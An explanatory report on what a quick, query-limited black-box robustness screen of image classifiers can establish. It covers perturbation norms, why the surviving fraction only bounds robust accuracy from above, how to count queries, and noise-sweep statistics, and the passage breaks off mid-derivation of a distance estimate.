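# What a quick, query-limited robustness test can establish about a model

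## What a quick robustness screen is for

A robustness screen is a quick first test of whether small changes to a model's inputs cause wrong answers. The tester sends inputs to the model and observes its outputs, without using its weights. The screen has two parts. In a *noise sweep*, the tester adds random noise of increasing strength to the inputs and records the error rate at each strength. In a *query-limited search*, the tester looks for a change to each input that causes a misclassification, and stops after a fixed number of queries (a query is one input sent and one output returned). Researchers developed these methods on image classifiers, where the definitions are easiest to state.

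### The basic definitions

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. An image input is a list of numbers $x$, one per pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier computes a score $f_c(x)$ for every class $c$, and its decision is the class with the highest score. A *perturbation* $\delta$ is a list of the same length that is added to $x$ to give the perturbed input $x+\delta$. The recurring example in this report is an invented classifier of 32×32 colour images, for which $x$ holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

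Any claim about "small" changes needs a measure of size, and testers mostly use one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. If a grey image of three pixels changes from (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.53, 0.20, 0.76), the change is $\delta$ = (0.03, 0, −0.04). Its ℓ2 norm is $\sqrt{0.0009+0.0016}$ = 0.05, and its ℓ∞ norm is 0.04. Brightening all three pixels by 0.04 instead would give the same ℓ∞ norm but a larger ℓ2 norm, about 0.069.

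The difference between the two norms is minor with three pixels but large with 3,072 numbers. Changing every number in the invented classifier's input by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, limits perturbations on small-image benchmarks to 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. The same perturbation is therefore exactly at the ℓ∞ limit but more than three times the ℓ2 limit. This limit is called the perturbation size and written $\varepsilon$, and a value for it is meaningful only if the norm is given.

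The term *adversarial example* comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who found that imperceptible changes to a test image could make a network misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such changes as small but intentionally worst-case. Formally, for an input $x$ with correct class $y$, the perturbed input $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

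$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \ne y.$$

That line has two unstated conditions. The classifier should label the unperturbed $x$ correctly, since otherwise there is no correct prediction to change. And $\varepsilon$ must be small enough that $y$ is still the true label of $x+\delta$. If the perturbation really turns a 3 into an 8, then "8" is the correct answer.

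*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. For $n$ test inputs,

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\arg\max_c f_c(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for all } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big].$$

The "for all" condition makes this hard to compute. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note, so in practice everyone approximates it.

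How a tester approximates depends on their access to the model. With *white-box* access, the tester has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how fast a score changes as each input number changes. With *black-box* access, the tester sees only outputs, either all the class scores or just the final label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not vice versa.

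Black-box search methods are often called "gradient-free", a term with two meanings. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, use it for attacks that have no access to true gradients but may still estimate them. To estimate the slope along a random direction $v$, the tester queries the model at $x+hv$ and $x-hv$, where $h$ is a small step, and divides the difference in score by $2h$. This takes two queries. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, use the term only for methods that never estimate a gradient, such as random search over candidate changes. A screen can use either kind, because both need only the model's outputs. Suya and colleagues report that gradient estimation tends to be better at shrinking a perturbation, while methods without it tend to be better at finding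 failures within a fixed limit on perturbation size, especially in ℓ∞.

### Why testers screen first

Testers sometimes have no alternative to a query-limited test. A company that sells access to a model through an interface returns only the model's outputs, and *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) gives third-party interfaces and proprietary models as common cases in which gradients are unavailable. The number of queries can also be limited, and Suya and colleagues list rate limits, the price per query and an attacker's wish to avoid suspicion as reasons.

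When the weights are available, people usually run a quick screen to save computation. The standard white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input a small step in a direction that raises the model's loss, then pulls it back inside the allowed region. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the long-standing advice is to take at least 1,000 steps per image. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) calculate that following this advice on the test set of ImageNet, a large image benchmark, takes as many passes as 100 epochs of training. AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used for the RobustBench leaderboard, takes up to 7,566 passes per image, according to *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026). In a hypothetical comparison of 20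 models on 1,000 test images each, that would be up to about 151 million passes.

Researchers respond to this pressure by running smaller tests. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes an evaluation that used a fixed 25% of the test images and omitted one of AutoAttack's four attacks. It attributes the smaller sample and other reductions to limited computing resources. The measured accuracies were roughly 0.5% above the leaderboard's. This error is small, but it is in the typical direction, since a weaker search makes a model look more robust.

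A robustness screen is quick because the tester caps the number of queries, not because black-box testing inherently needs few. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on common image benchmarks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, while black-box attacks often need orders of magnitude more queries, and more than 100,000 is not unusual.

The query cap relies on fragile models failing early. There is some white-box evidence for this, since Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three PGD steps to fool an undefended ImageNet classifier. But defences can make a model much harder to fool. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested one of the strongest attacks that build a perturbation on a substitute model and then try it on the target. Its success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target had a 2020 defence based on adversarial training, which means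 training on perturbed images. A short black-box test will therefore identify the fragile models in a batch fairly well but probably rank the hardened ones poorly.

*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) uses another quick pre-test, a diagnostic score that is about thirty times faster to compute than PGD. It reports that the score ranks models much as AutoAttack does, with a Kendall's rank correlation τ of at least 0.81, where 1 means the same order. But the score relies on the network's internal features, so a tester without the weights can't use it, and one independent researcher did the validation.

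A screen should leave the tester with a list of failures and a decision about deeper work. Each entry records the original input, the perturbed input, the correct label, the model's wrong answer and the size of the change. The list saves effort because a white-box follow-up can skip the inputs that the screen already broke, just as AutoAttack runs each of its attacks only on the images that earlier attacks did not break.

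Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 images, with perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255. It misclassifies 100 images without any perturbation, and the quick search finds perturbations that make it misclassify 280 more. White-box analysis at the same limit then only has to cover the remaining 620. A model that fails on most images may go back to its developers without further testing, since an exact count of its failures would change little. The more compute-intensive white-box analysis is better used on a model that did well in the quick test, because its robustness is still uncertain.

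### Three kinds of result

Reports on robustness mix three kinds of result, and a good deal of confusion comes from reading one as another.

A *found failure* is a specific perturbed input, within the stated limit, that the model gets wrong. Anyone with access to the model can verify it by sending the input again. A failure found by random sampling counts as much as one found by a long optimisation.

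An *estimated failure rate* is a statement about random noise. The tester draws $m$ samples from a stated distribution, counts $k$ errors, and reports $k/m$ as an estimate of how often noise of that kind causes an error. This is a perfectly good quantity if the worry is sensor noise. As evidence about worst cases it is weak, for a reason that Carlini and colleagues illustrate with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. The chance that a million trials reveal even one failure is

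$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^{6}}\approx 0.001,$$

or just under 0.1%. Such a system would nearly always get a clean record, and an adversary who can steer the input has no need to wait for the billionth draw.

Szegedy and colleagues measured this gap early on. They trained two small networks on handwritten digits and crafted perturbations that reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%. The average size of those perturbations, as a root mean square per pixel, was 0.058 for one network and 0.065 for the other. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger on the same scale, caused no errors in either network. Even at 0.3, the noise produced error rates of only 5% and 4.3%. They described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. Their networks were tiny by present standards and they used gradients to craft the perturbations,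 so the numbers don't carry over to a modern model under a black-box search. But a modern model can also have a near-zero error rate under noise and still misclassify some input close to every image.

Neither half of the screen can produce a *certificate*, which is a proof, or a claim with a stated error probability, that no allowed perturbation changes a particular classifier's decision on a given input.

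### Why the surviving fraction is an upper bound

Robust accuracy counts an input only if the classifier labels it correctly under every change within the limit. One verified misclassification within the limit therefore proves that the input is not robust, and no later test can reverse this. To verify the misclassification, the tester has to confirm the size of the change, the true label and the wrong answer, and the classifier has to be deterministic. A classifier that draws random numbers as it runs may give different answers for the same input, and Croce and colleagues note that even the definition of robust accuracy then changes.

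An unsuccessful search shows only that the perturbations it tried did not work; others still might. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack succeeds, and nobody can run every attack. Uesato and colleagues found that several defences of their day resisted the attack methods then in use but still had adversarial examples. PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy under the original style of evaluation but less than 10% under their stronger attack. The accuracy of another defence, which cleaned up images before classification, fell from 75% to 0%.

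A failure is also better evidence than a pass about how a model will do under a different threat model (the set of input changes, attacker goals and access that a claim covers). Carlini and colleagues think a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too, but passing the norm-bounded test doesn't imply that the model will withstand realistic changes.

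This asymmetry fixes the meaning of the number that a search produces. Call the share of inputs for which the search found no misclassification within its budget the *surviving fraction*, SF. Images that the model gets wrong with no perturbation count as failures, since $\delta=0$ is always allowed. For each input $i$, let $r_i=1$ if the input is truly robust and 0 otherwise, and let $s_i=1$ if it survived the search and 0 otherwise. If $r_i=1$, there is no misclassification to find, so the search must come back empty and $s_i=1$. If $r_i=0$, then $s_i$ can be either. In both cases $r_i\le s_i$, and averaging over the tested inputs gives

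$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac1n\sum_i r_i\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i s_i=\mathrm{SF}.$$

In the invented example, 620 of 1,000 images survived the search, so robust accuracy on those images could be anywhere from 0% to 62%. The upper limit doesn't depend on how the search works, so this reasoning applies to any method and any budget. It applies only to the images tested, and a claim about other images needs a further statistical step.

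The literature often states the same result in terms of error instead of accuracy. Uesato and colleagues write that any attack gives a lower bound on adversarial risk, which is the expected worst-case loss. A lower bound on error is an upper bound on accuracy. The denominator can also differ between papers. Djilani and colleagues report attack success rates, which they prefer because robust accuracy mixes in the model's ordinary accuracy. If the invented tester counts only the 900 images that the model first got right, the success rate is 280/900, or about 31%. Subtracting that from 100% gives 69%, which is the fraction of those 900 images that survived, not the fraction of all the images tested.

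A tester who runs several searches gets a tighter bound by counting an input as surviving only if it survived all of them. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, contrasts this with the habit of listing an error rate for each attack and quoting the worst. If ten searches each break a different tenth of the images, the worst error rate listed is 10%, although no image survived all ten. As the number of searches grows, with each breaking an equal and separate share of the images, the understatement approaches 100 percentage points.

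How tight the bound is depends on the search, and the surviving fraction alone doesn't show how tight it is. Scionis and colleagues note that a high figure may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that testing with a fixed set of attacks cannot show which. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) compares eleven black-box attacks on eight ballot classifiers. Six of the models scored 1.000 against one of the attacks, while five of the eight had their lowest score across all eleven against Square Attack, a random-search method. The attacks permit different kinds of change, so the scores are not eleven bounds on one quantity, but a reader who saw only the 1.000 could not infer the others.

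Croce and colleagues describe a defence whose upper bound on robust accuracy kept falling with further testing. The paper that introduced the defence reported 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%. When the researchers reran only AutoAttack's black-box component, Square Attack, with 30 random restarts instead of one, the figure fell to 7.4%, which is also an upper bound.

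## Fixing the claim, the access and the query budget

The surviving fraction is an upper bound on robust accuracy only for the chosen images, perturbation limit and definition of failure. The tester should write those choices down before sending the first query. Someone who makes them after seeing results can change the limit, drop an inconvenient image or try another random seed until the figure looks right, even without meaning to cheat. The record should cover the claim, the allowed perturbations, the kind of failure, the access, the choice of inputs, the random seeds, the query budget and the stopping rule.

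### The claim and what counts as a failure

Suppose a developer claims that a classifier has robust accuracy of at least 70% at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The claim covers every perturbation within that limit, however long it takes to find, so the query cap only saves the tester effort.

If the developer claims that the classifier withstands an outsider limited to 1,000 queries per image, the cap is instead a restriction on the attacker. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) defines the query-limited setting this way, and gives the example of a million-query attack that costs $2,400. Even for this narrower claim, testing with one search method gives only an upper bound on robustness, since the outsider may have a better method.

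The entry for allowed perturbations needs a norm, a limit, the valid range of input values and a rule for rounding. Common image formats store each value as one of 256 levels, which makes the smallest possible change 1/255. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, point out that earlier black-box attacks used continuous values instead. For the invented classifier, an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 numbers, changes each one by about 0.009, or 2.3 levels. Rounding to the nearest level can then move the image by up to 0.11 in ℓ2 norm, more than a fifth of the limit. The tester should therefore round the image before measuring the perturbation and querying the model.

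The definition of an adversarial example accepts any wrong label, which makes the failure *untargeted*. A *targeted* failure needs one chosen wrong label $t$:

$$\arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta)=t.$$

Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but the reverse doesn't hold, so targeted searches usually fail on more images. Covering every possible target also takes more queries, since ten classes require nine searches per image. Untargeted failure is the sensible default for a screen unless people are worried about one particular confusion.

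### What the tester can see

Suya and colleagues classify black-box attacks by four features of the attacker's position. The most basic is whether the attacker can query the model interactively, adjusting each input in light of earlier answers. A query-limited search needs this access. Without it, an attacker has to prepare an input elsewhere and hope it works on the model.

A model's interface may return all the class scores, the scores of just the top $k$ classes, or only the label. Top-$k$ feedback is common in commercial services, yet only one of the 164 attacks in the survey was designed specifically for it. This gap matters little for an untargeted search, because most score-based searches need only the score of the correct class, and that class stays on top until the search succeeds. In a targeted search, however, the chosen class may be missing from the top $k$.

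Label-only access makes the search much harder. For targeted attacks, Suya and colleagues say the best label-only method succeeds 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while methods that see all the scores succeed almost every time. A surviving fraction of 80% could therefore reflect the tester's limited access more than the model's robustness. A tester who can see the scores should use them when the claim covers all perturbations, even if real attackers would see only labels.

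The remaining two features are how much the attacker's own data overlaps with the model's training data (not at all, partially or completely) and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful substitute model. A ready-made substitute also counts. Someone who downloads a public ImageNet model to help attack another ImageNet model benefits from complete overlap without having any of the training images.

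Using these categories, Suya and colleagues found that published comparisons often gave the competing attacks unequal access. One paper compared its new attack, which used substitute models, with Square Attack, which used none. The new attack averaged 1,242 queries and Square Attack averaged 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four substitutes. This version first tried perturbations prepared on the substitutes and ran the ordinary search only on images where those failed. Its average fell to 117 queries.

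Other pitfalls came from when researchers stopped their attacks and which attacks and models they tested. Researchers usually give every substitute-based attack the same number of steps. When Suya and colleagues instead gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of images, one attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. Many papers also tested only untargeted attacks on undefended models, where nearly every attack succeeds if the perturbation limit is generous. In one such test, about 35% of the images were misclassified on Square Attack's first query, which adds random noise before the attack has received any feedback. A screen should report how many images fail at that first query, because readers could otherwise easily mistake a large number of failures for evidence of a strong search.

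These comparisons were between attacks, but the same mistakes distort judgements about models. For instance, a test at a very generous limit makes all undefended models look equally bad.

### Counting queries

A budget of "1,000 queries" could apply to each image or to the whole test. A cap of 1,000 queries per image on 200 images allows at most 200,000 in total. A shared pool of 200,000 with no per-image cap has the same maximum, but a single hard image could use 20,000 of them. The two rules can produce different surviving fractions from the same search method, so the record should state both the per-image cap and the total. It should also state what happens to queries left over when an image fails early.

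Restarts also count toward the query budget, so a search run from five random seeds can use up to 5,000 queries per image. When a test combines different searches, the queries from each count too. Scionis and colleagues divide one total budget among several gradient-based attacks instead of giving each attack its own. Their procedure gave some attacks only 100–200 of a possible 1,000 queries because running them longer rarely improved the result.

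Gradients complicate the query count because a backward pass takes computation but doesn't produce another model output. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a benchmark of gradient-based attacks whose budget includes both forward and backward passes. If only forward passes counted, a gradient attack with 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes would appear to use the same budget as a black-box search with 1,000 queries.

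**Randomised models.** Suppose a classifier that makes random choices as it runs mislabels an unperturbed image on 0.5% of calls. Over 1,000 queries, the chance of at least one wrong answer is

$$1-(1-0.005)^{1000}\approx 0.993.$$

If a model's answers vary randomly between calls, a search that accepts a single wrong answer would "break" nearly every image the model sometimes mislabels, just by repeating the query. The tester needs a stricter definition, for example a wrong label on more than half of 100 fresh calls, each of which counts as a query. Averaging ten calls per candidate during the search would limit it to 100 candidates under a cap of 1,000 queries. Randomness can also hide real failures. Sitawarin and colleagues cite work in which small amounts of random input noise impeded all the label-only attacks of the time, although preprocessing defences of this kind had largely failed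 against white-box attacks.

**Preprocessing.** A deployed system usually crops, resizes or compresses an image before the classifier receives it. The tester must decide whether to treat these steps as part of the tested system, and at which point to measure the perturbation. Sitawarin and colleagues ran a standard label-only attack on an ImageNet classifier and found misclassifications at an average ℓ2 distance of 3.7. With a preprocessor in front of the same classifier, the average rose to as much as 28.5. More iterations and careful tuning didn't eliminate the difference.

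Much of the attack's effort had gone into changes that the preprocessor removed. For instance, cropping an image from 256×256 to 224×224 pixels discards 23% of the pixels, so changing them has no effect. Sitawarin and colleagues wrote attacks that first identify the preprocessor, often with a few hundred queries, then account for it. These attacks were about as effective as attacks on a classifier without one. The identification queries serve all the images, so they should count toward the total, not toward any one image's cap.

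A test on the model alone can overstate what an outsider could do to the service built on it, while a search that ignores the service's preprocessing can make the service look more robust than it is. Recent papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom, 2025) tested cloud services directly and found attacks less effective than that. The related *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022) notes that shrinking a high-resolution image first reduces the space a search has to sample. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, 2025) reports that black-box work on face recognition often overlooks preprocessing. If the claim is about a service, the tester should query the whole service and design the search around what is known about its preprocessing.

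**Substitute models.** The 95% drop from 2,317 queries to 117 leaves out the work done on the four substitutes. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, compared 29 query-based attacks and also found that the most query-efficient score-based methods used substitutes. Those methods may be an excellent choice for someone who has a good substitute. *TransferBench* argues that evaluations of attacks built on several substitutes have been too optimistic, partly because they neglected robust targets and the choice of substitutes. It also questions whether the few queries to the target were needed.

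The simplest remedy is to report each resource separately. *Fair ASR* (2026), which covers attempts to bypass language models' safety training, uses calls to the target model as its main budget and reports calls to the attacker's helper models separately. An image screen can do the same and report local computing time as a third figure. Time matters because it can change which attack looks stronger. Suya and colleagues found that one label-only attack succeeded on more images than a rival at low query counts, but the rival did much better when they compared the two by running time.

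Average queries per success is a poor summary on its own. Suppose search A breaks 50 images at 40 queries each, while search B breaks the same 50 at 40 queries each and another 50 at 600 each. B's average is 320, eight times A's, even though B broke twice as many images. *GRAPE* (2026) reports both the number of queries to the first success and the success rate within a fixed budget, and a screen should do the same.

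### More images or more queries per image

A tester with a fixed total of $T$ queries can test $n$ images with $q$ queries each, where $nq=T$. Testing more images reduces the sampling error, which is the chance difference between the tested images and the larger set they came from, but it leaves fewer queries per image and so weakens the search.

Let $S(q)$ be the fraction of that larger set that would survive a search of $q$ queries, and let RA be the robust accuracy on the same set. For a random sample of $n$ images, the expected squared gap between the measured surviving fraction and RA is

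$$\frac{S(q)\,(1-S(q))}{n}+\big(S(q)-\mathrm{RA}\big)^2.$$

The square root of the first term is the standard error, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The second term comes from failures that the search misses, and testing more images doesn't reduce it. In the table below, all values of $S(q)$ and the true robust accuracy of 40% are invented. The total is always 200,000 queries.

| Images | Queries per image | $S(q)$ | Standard error (points) | Excess over RA (points) | Typical total error (points) |
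|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 62% | 1.5 | 22 | 22.1 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 50% | 3.5 | 10 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 4,000 | 44% | 7.0 | 4 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 42% | 11.0 | 2 | 11.2 |

The test on 1,000 images gives the most precise figure but also the most misleading one. With these numbers, 50 images would be best, but a real tester can't work that out because the screen doesn't show how far its figure exceeds RA. The tester can easily estimate the standard error in advance, so it makes sense to choose enough images to make the sampling error tolerable and use the remaining queries for the search.

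With 200 images, the standard error of the success rate is at most 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin is at most about seven points either way. That is precise enough to decide whether a model deserves deeper testing, but not to rank two models three points apart. Zheng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, and checked the choice by drawing five such sets at random. The success rates and average query counts barely changed from set to set, although the results for single images varied widely. With sets of 200, the variation between sets should be about 2.2 times as large.

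The number of queries needed also varies widely between images. Zheng and colleagues found that some images resisted every attack or required a great many queries, and these tended to lie far from the model's decision boundary. Easy images leave most of their query allowance unused. A tester could plan to use those leftover queries on the images that have resisted attack so far, as long as the tester records this rule at the start.

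### The invented screen

The invented classifier now gets a complete test plan, with RobustBench's ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

| Decision | Entry for the invented screen |
|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier keeps its correct label under every allowed change; the screen measures on how many images this survives testing |
| Allowed perturbations | ℓ2 norm up to 0.5; all 3,072 values stay between 0 and 1, in steps of 1/255 |
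| Failure | Untargeted: any wrong label |
| Access | All class scores from a deterministic classifier; no weights and no substitute models |
| Inputs | 200 random test images that the classifier labels correctly |
| Seeds | Separate recorded seeds for choosing images, drawing noise and running the search |
| Noise budget | σ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, with 300 draws per image and level: 180,000 queries |
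| Search budget | Up to 1,000 queries per image: at most 200,000 |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first misclassification within the limit, or at the cap; unused queries lapse |

The two parts add up to at most 380,000 queries, or 1,900 per image, plus a few hundred for choosing images and confirming failures. At the price in the example by Ilyas and colleagues, the 380,000 queries would cost about $912. The limit per image is roughly a quarter of the maximum number of passes that AutoAttack needs, so the test is only relatively quick.

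Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each of 3,072 values has a typical ℓ2 norm of $\sigma\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55σ. Before any clipping to the valid range, the three noise levels have typical norms of about 2.8, 5.5 and 13.9. Even the smallest is more than five times the search limit of 0.5. An error during the noise sweep therefore doesn't count as a failure under the ℓ2 claim, and the tester can't remove the image from the list of survivors because of it.

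Because all 200 images start out correctly labelled, the final percentage refers only to images of that kind. If 120 of them survive the search, the result is 60%. To get the surviving fraction over all test images, the tester multiplies by the accuracy $A$ on unperturbed images:

$$\mathrm{SF}_{\text{all}}=A\times \mathrm{SF}_{\text{correct}}.$$

The invented classifier has an accuracy of 90%, so the figure for all images is 0.9 × 60% = 54%. To calculate this, the tester has to record how many images it took to find 200 that the model classified correctly (about 222 here) or measure the accuracy separately.

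Whether survival is measured over all images or only correctly labelled ones can change a comparison. Suppose one model has 95% accuracy and half of its correctly labelled images survive, while another has 80% accuracy and 60% survive. The second model is ten percentage points ahead among correctly labelled images, but over all images the two are practically tied, at 47.5% and 48%.

Suya and colleagues tested several models on the same 100 ImageNet images, chosen because every model classified them correctly. This avoids ambiguity about what counts as a failure, but such images are probably easier than average and likely to lie further from the decision boundaries. The surviving fraction may therefore be higher than it would be across all the images a given model labels correctly, and multiplying it by that model's accuracy won't correct this.

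## Running and reading a noise sweep

Errors in the noise sweep don't count against the ℓ2 claim, but they show how often noise makes the model err. They also give a rough estimate of the distance from each image to the nearest misclassification, which suggests where a search will succeed quickly. Elementary statistics are enough to estimate the error rates, but estimating the distances requires an assumption about the shape of the region in which the model errs, and real models satisfy that assumption only partly.

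### The procedure

The tester first chooses the type of noise. Gaussian noise adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to every value in the image. Uniform noise draws each change from a fixed range, such as −0.03 to 0.03, which keeps the perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks* (Rossolini, 2026) rescales each random perturbation to a chosen norm so that the noise and the attack have the same size. Gaussian noise is the natural choice for a screen because the distance estimate relies on it. If the concern is a particular camera, the tester should also imitate that camera's noise.

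The next choice is the set of strengths. The weakest should resemble conditions the model will meet in use, and the strongest should cause errors on a fair number of images, since a curve that never leaves zero gives little information about distance. For every image and strength, the tester then does the following:

1. Draw a fresh noise pattern from the recorded seed and add it to the image.
2. Clip the result to the valid range and round it to the nearest of the 256 levels.
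3. Send it to the model and record the label. With score access, also record the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score.
4. Repeat until the number of draws fixed in advance is complete.

Clipping pixel values to the valid range weakens the noise. On a black pixel, about half of the Gaussian draws are negative, and clipping sets the result back to zero. Very dark or very bright images therefore receive less noise than the nominal σ, so the tester should record the actual norm of each perturbation. Rounding has little effect at σ = 0.05, which is about 13 levels on the 0–255 scale.

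The formulas below assume a fixed number of draws, so they don't apply if the tester adds draws after an unlucky error or stops as soon as the record looks good. The noise should also be independent between images. If the tester uses the same 300 noise patterns on every image, each image's error rate is still sound, but one unusual pattern can affect many images at once, which makes the average less certain than it would be with the same number of independent draws. Reusing patterns across two *models* is a good idea, because both then receive identical inputs.

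A noise sweep gives one curve of error rate against noise strength for each image, plus a summary over all images. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use mean squared error instead of wrong labels, and analyse robustness within and between data sets with "robustness curves". They also treat the network as a black box.

The summary needs more than an average. Let $\hat p_i$ be the share of wrong answers on noisy versions of image $i$. The tester should report both

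$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[\hat p_i>\rho],$$

where $\rho$ is an error rate that people consider too high, such as 1%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 models, report equivalents of both figures, and the two can leave quite different impressions. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, and added uniform noise of up to 0.03 per value. The network labelled 97.64% of the noisy images correctly on average. Yet about 10% of the images had an error rate above 1%, so the errors were far from evenly spread.

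Both figures cover only images that the model labels correctly without noise, because a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer under noise is stable but not robust. Zhang and colleagues examined the code behind an earlier noise-training method and found that it apparently counted images the model had got wrong from the start.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the model misclassifies noisy versions of one image with an unknown probability $p$. The chance that $n$ independent draws produce no error at all is $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, the tester finds the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

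$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If 300 draws produce no errors, the 95% upper bound on the image's error rate is 0.99%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would produce no errors. For $n$ draws, the bound is approximately $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

When some draws do produce errors, the *Clopper–Pearson interval* applies the same reasoning at both ends. For $k$ errors in $n$ draws, its upper end is the error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would have had a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which $k$ or more would have had a 2.5% chance. The upper end $p_U$, for example, solves

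$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom nj p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=0.025.$$

For 3 errors in 300 draws, the interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so an estimate of 1% from 300 draws is quite loose. The interval is conservative, meaning it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time and often more. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is useless when the draws contain no errors, because its width is then zero, which wrongly implies that errors are impossible.

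The two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit for 0 errors in 300 draws is 1.2%. A one-sided limit allows the full 5% at the upper end, which gives 0.99%. Either figure is fine as long as it is labeled one-sided or two-sided.

**Many images at once.** The 95% applies to one image. If all 200 images in the invented screen had a true error rate of 1%, about ten of them would still get through 300 draws without an error, and a reader who picked out those ten would be wrong about every one. To make the bounds hold for all 200 images together with 95% confidence, the tester can divide the 5% by 200 and use 0.025% for each image. The bound after 300 clean draws then rises to

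$$1-0.00025^{1/300}\approx 2.7\%.$$

Keeping it at 1% would take 826 draws per image instead of 300.

If none of the 60,000 draws at one noise strength produces an error, the average error rate across these 200 images is below 0.005% with 95% confidence. An average that low is still possible if one image has an error rate of nearly 1% and the other 199 have none. For conclusions about the larger set that the images came from, the sample size is 200 images, not 60,000 draws. If all 200 pass, up to 1.5% of the images in the larger set could still fail the same test, at the same confidence level.

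Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, prove a bound of the same kind for a chosen alternative class. They take the smallest margin over all the draws. If it isn't negative, and the number of draws satisfies

$$N\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\delta+1\Big),$$

then noise causes that error with a probability of at most $\epsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$. For an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence this asks for 800 draws, while the exact formula above needs 299. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a tester who only counts errors can use the exact one. Both work for any noise distribution and any network, however large.

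Anderson and Sojoudi also search for the largest noise range that a network tolerates, drawing new samples each time they change the range. On networks that classify handwritten digits, these ranges were up to 4,300% larger than those from an older method built on worst-case bounds. The older method's ranges stayed close to the worst-case ones. Anderson and Sojoudi call their result a robustness certificate, but it concerns the probability of an error under noise, so an adversarial example can still exist well inside the range.

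### From an error rate to a distance

The distance estimate comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. It assumes that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near the image, so that all the errors lie on the far side of a plane, in a region called a *half-space*.

Let $d$ be the distance from the image to this plane, and let $w$ be the direction of length 1 that points straight at it. A perturbation $z$ causes an error if it moves the image at least $d$ in that direction, that is, if $w\cdot z\ge d$. When $z$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every value, $w\cdot z$ is itself a normal random number with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. The error rate μ is therefore

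$$\mu=P(w\cdot z\ge d)=\Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Solving for the distance gives

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

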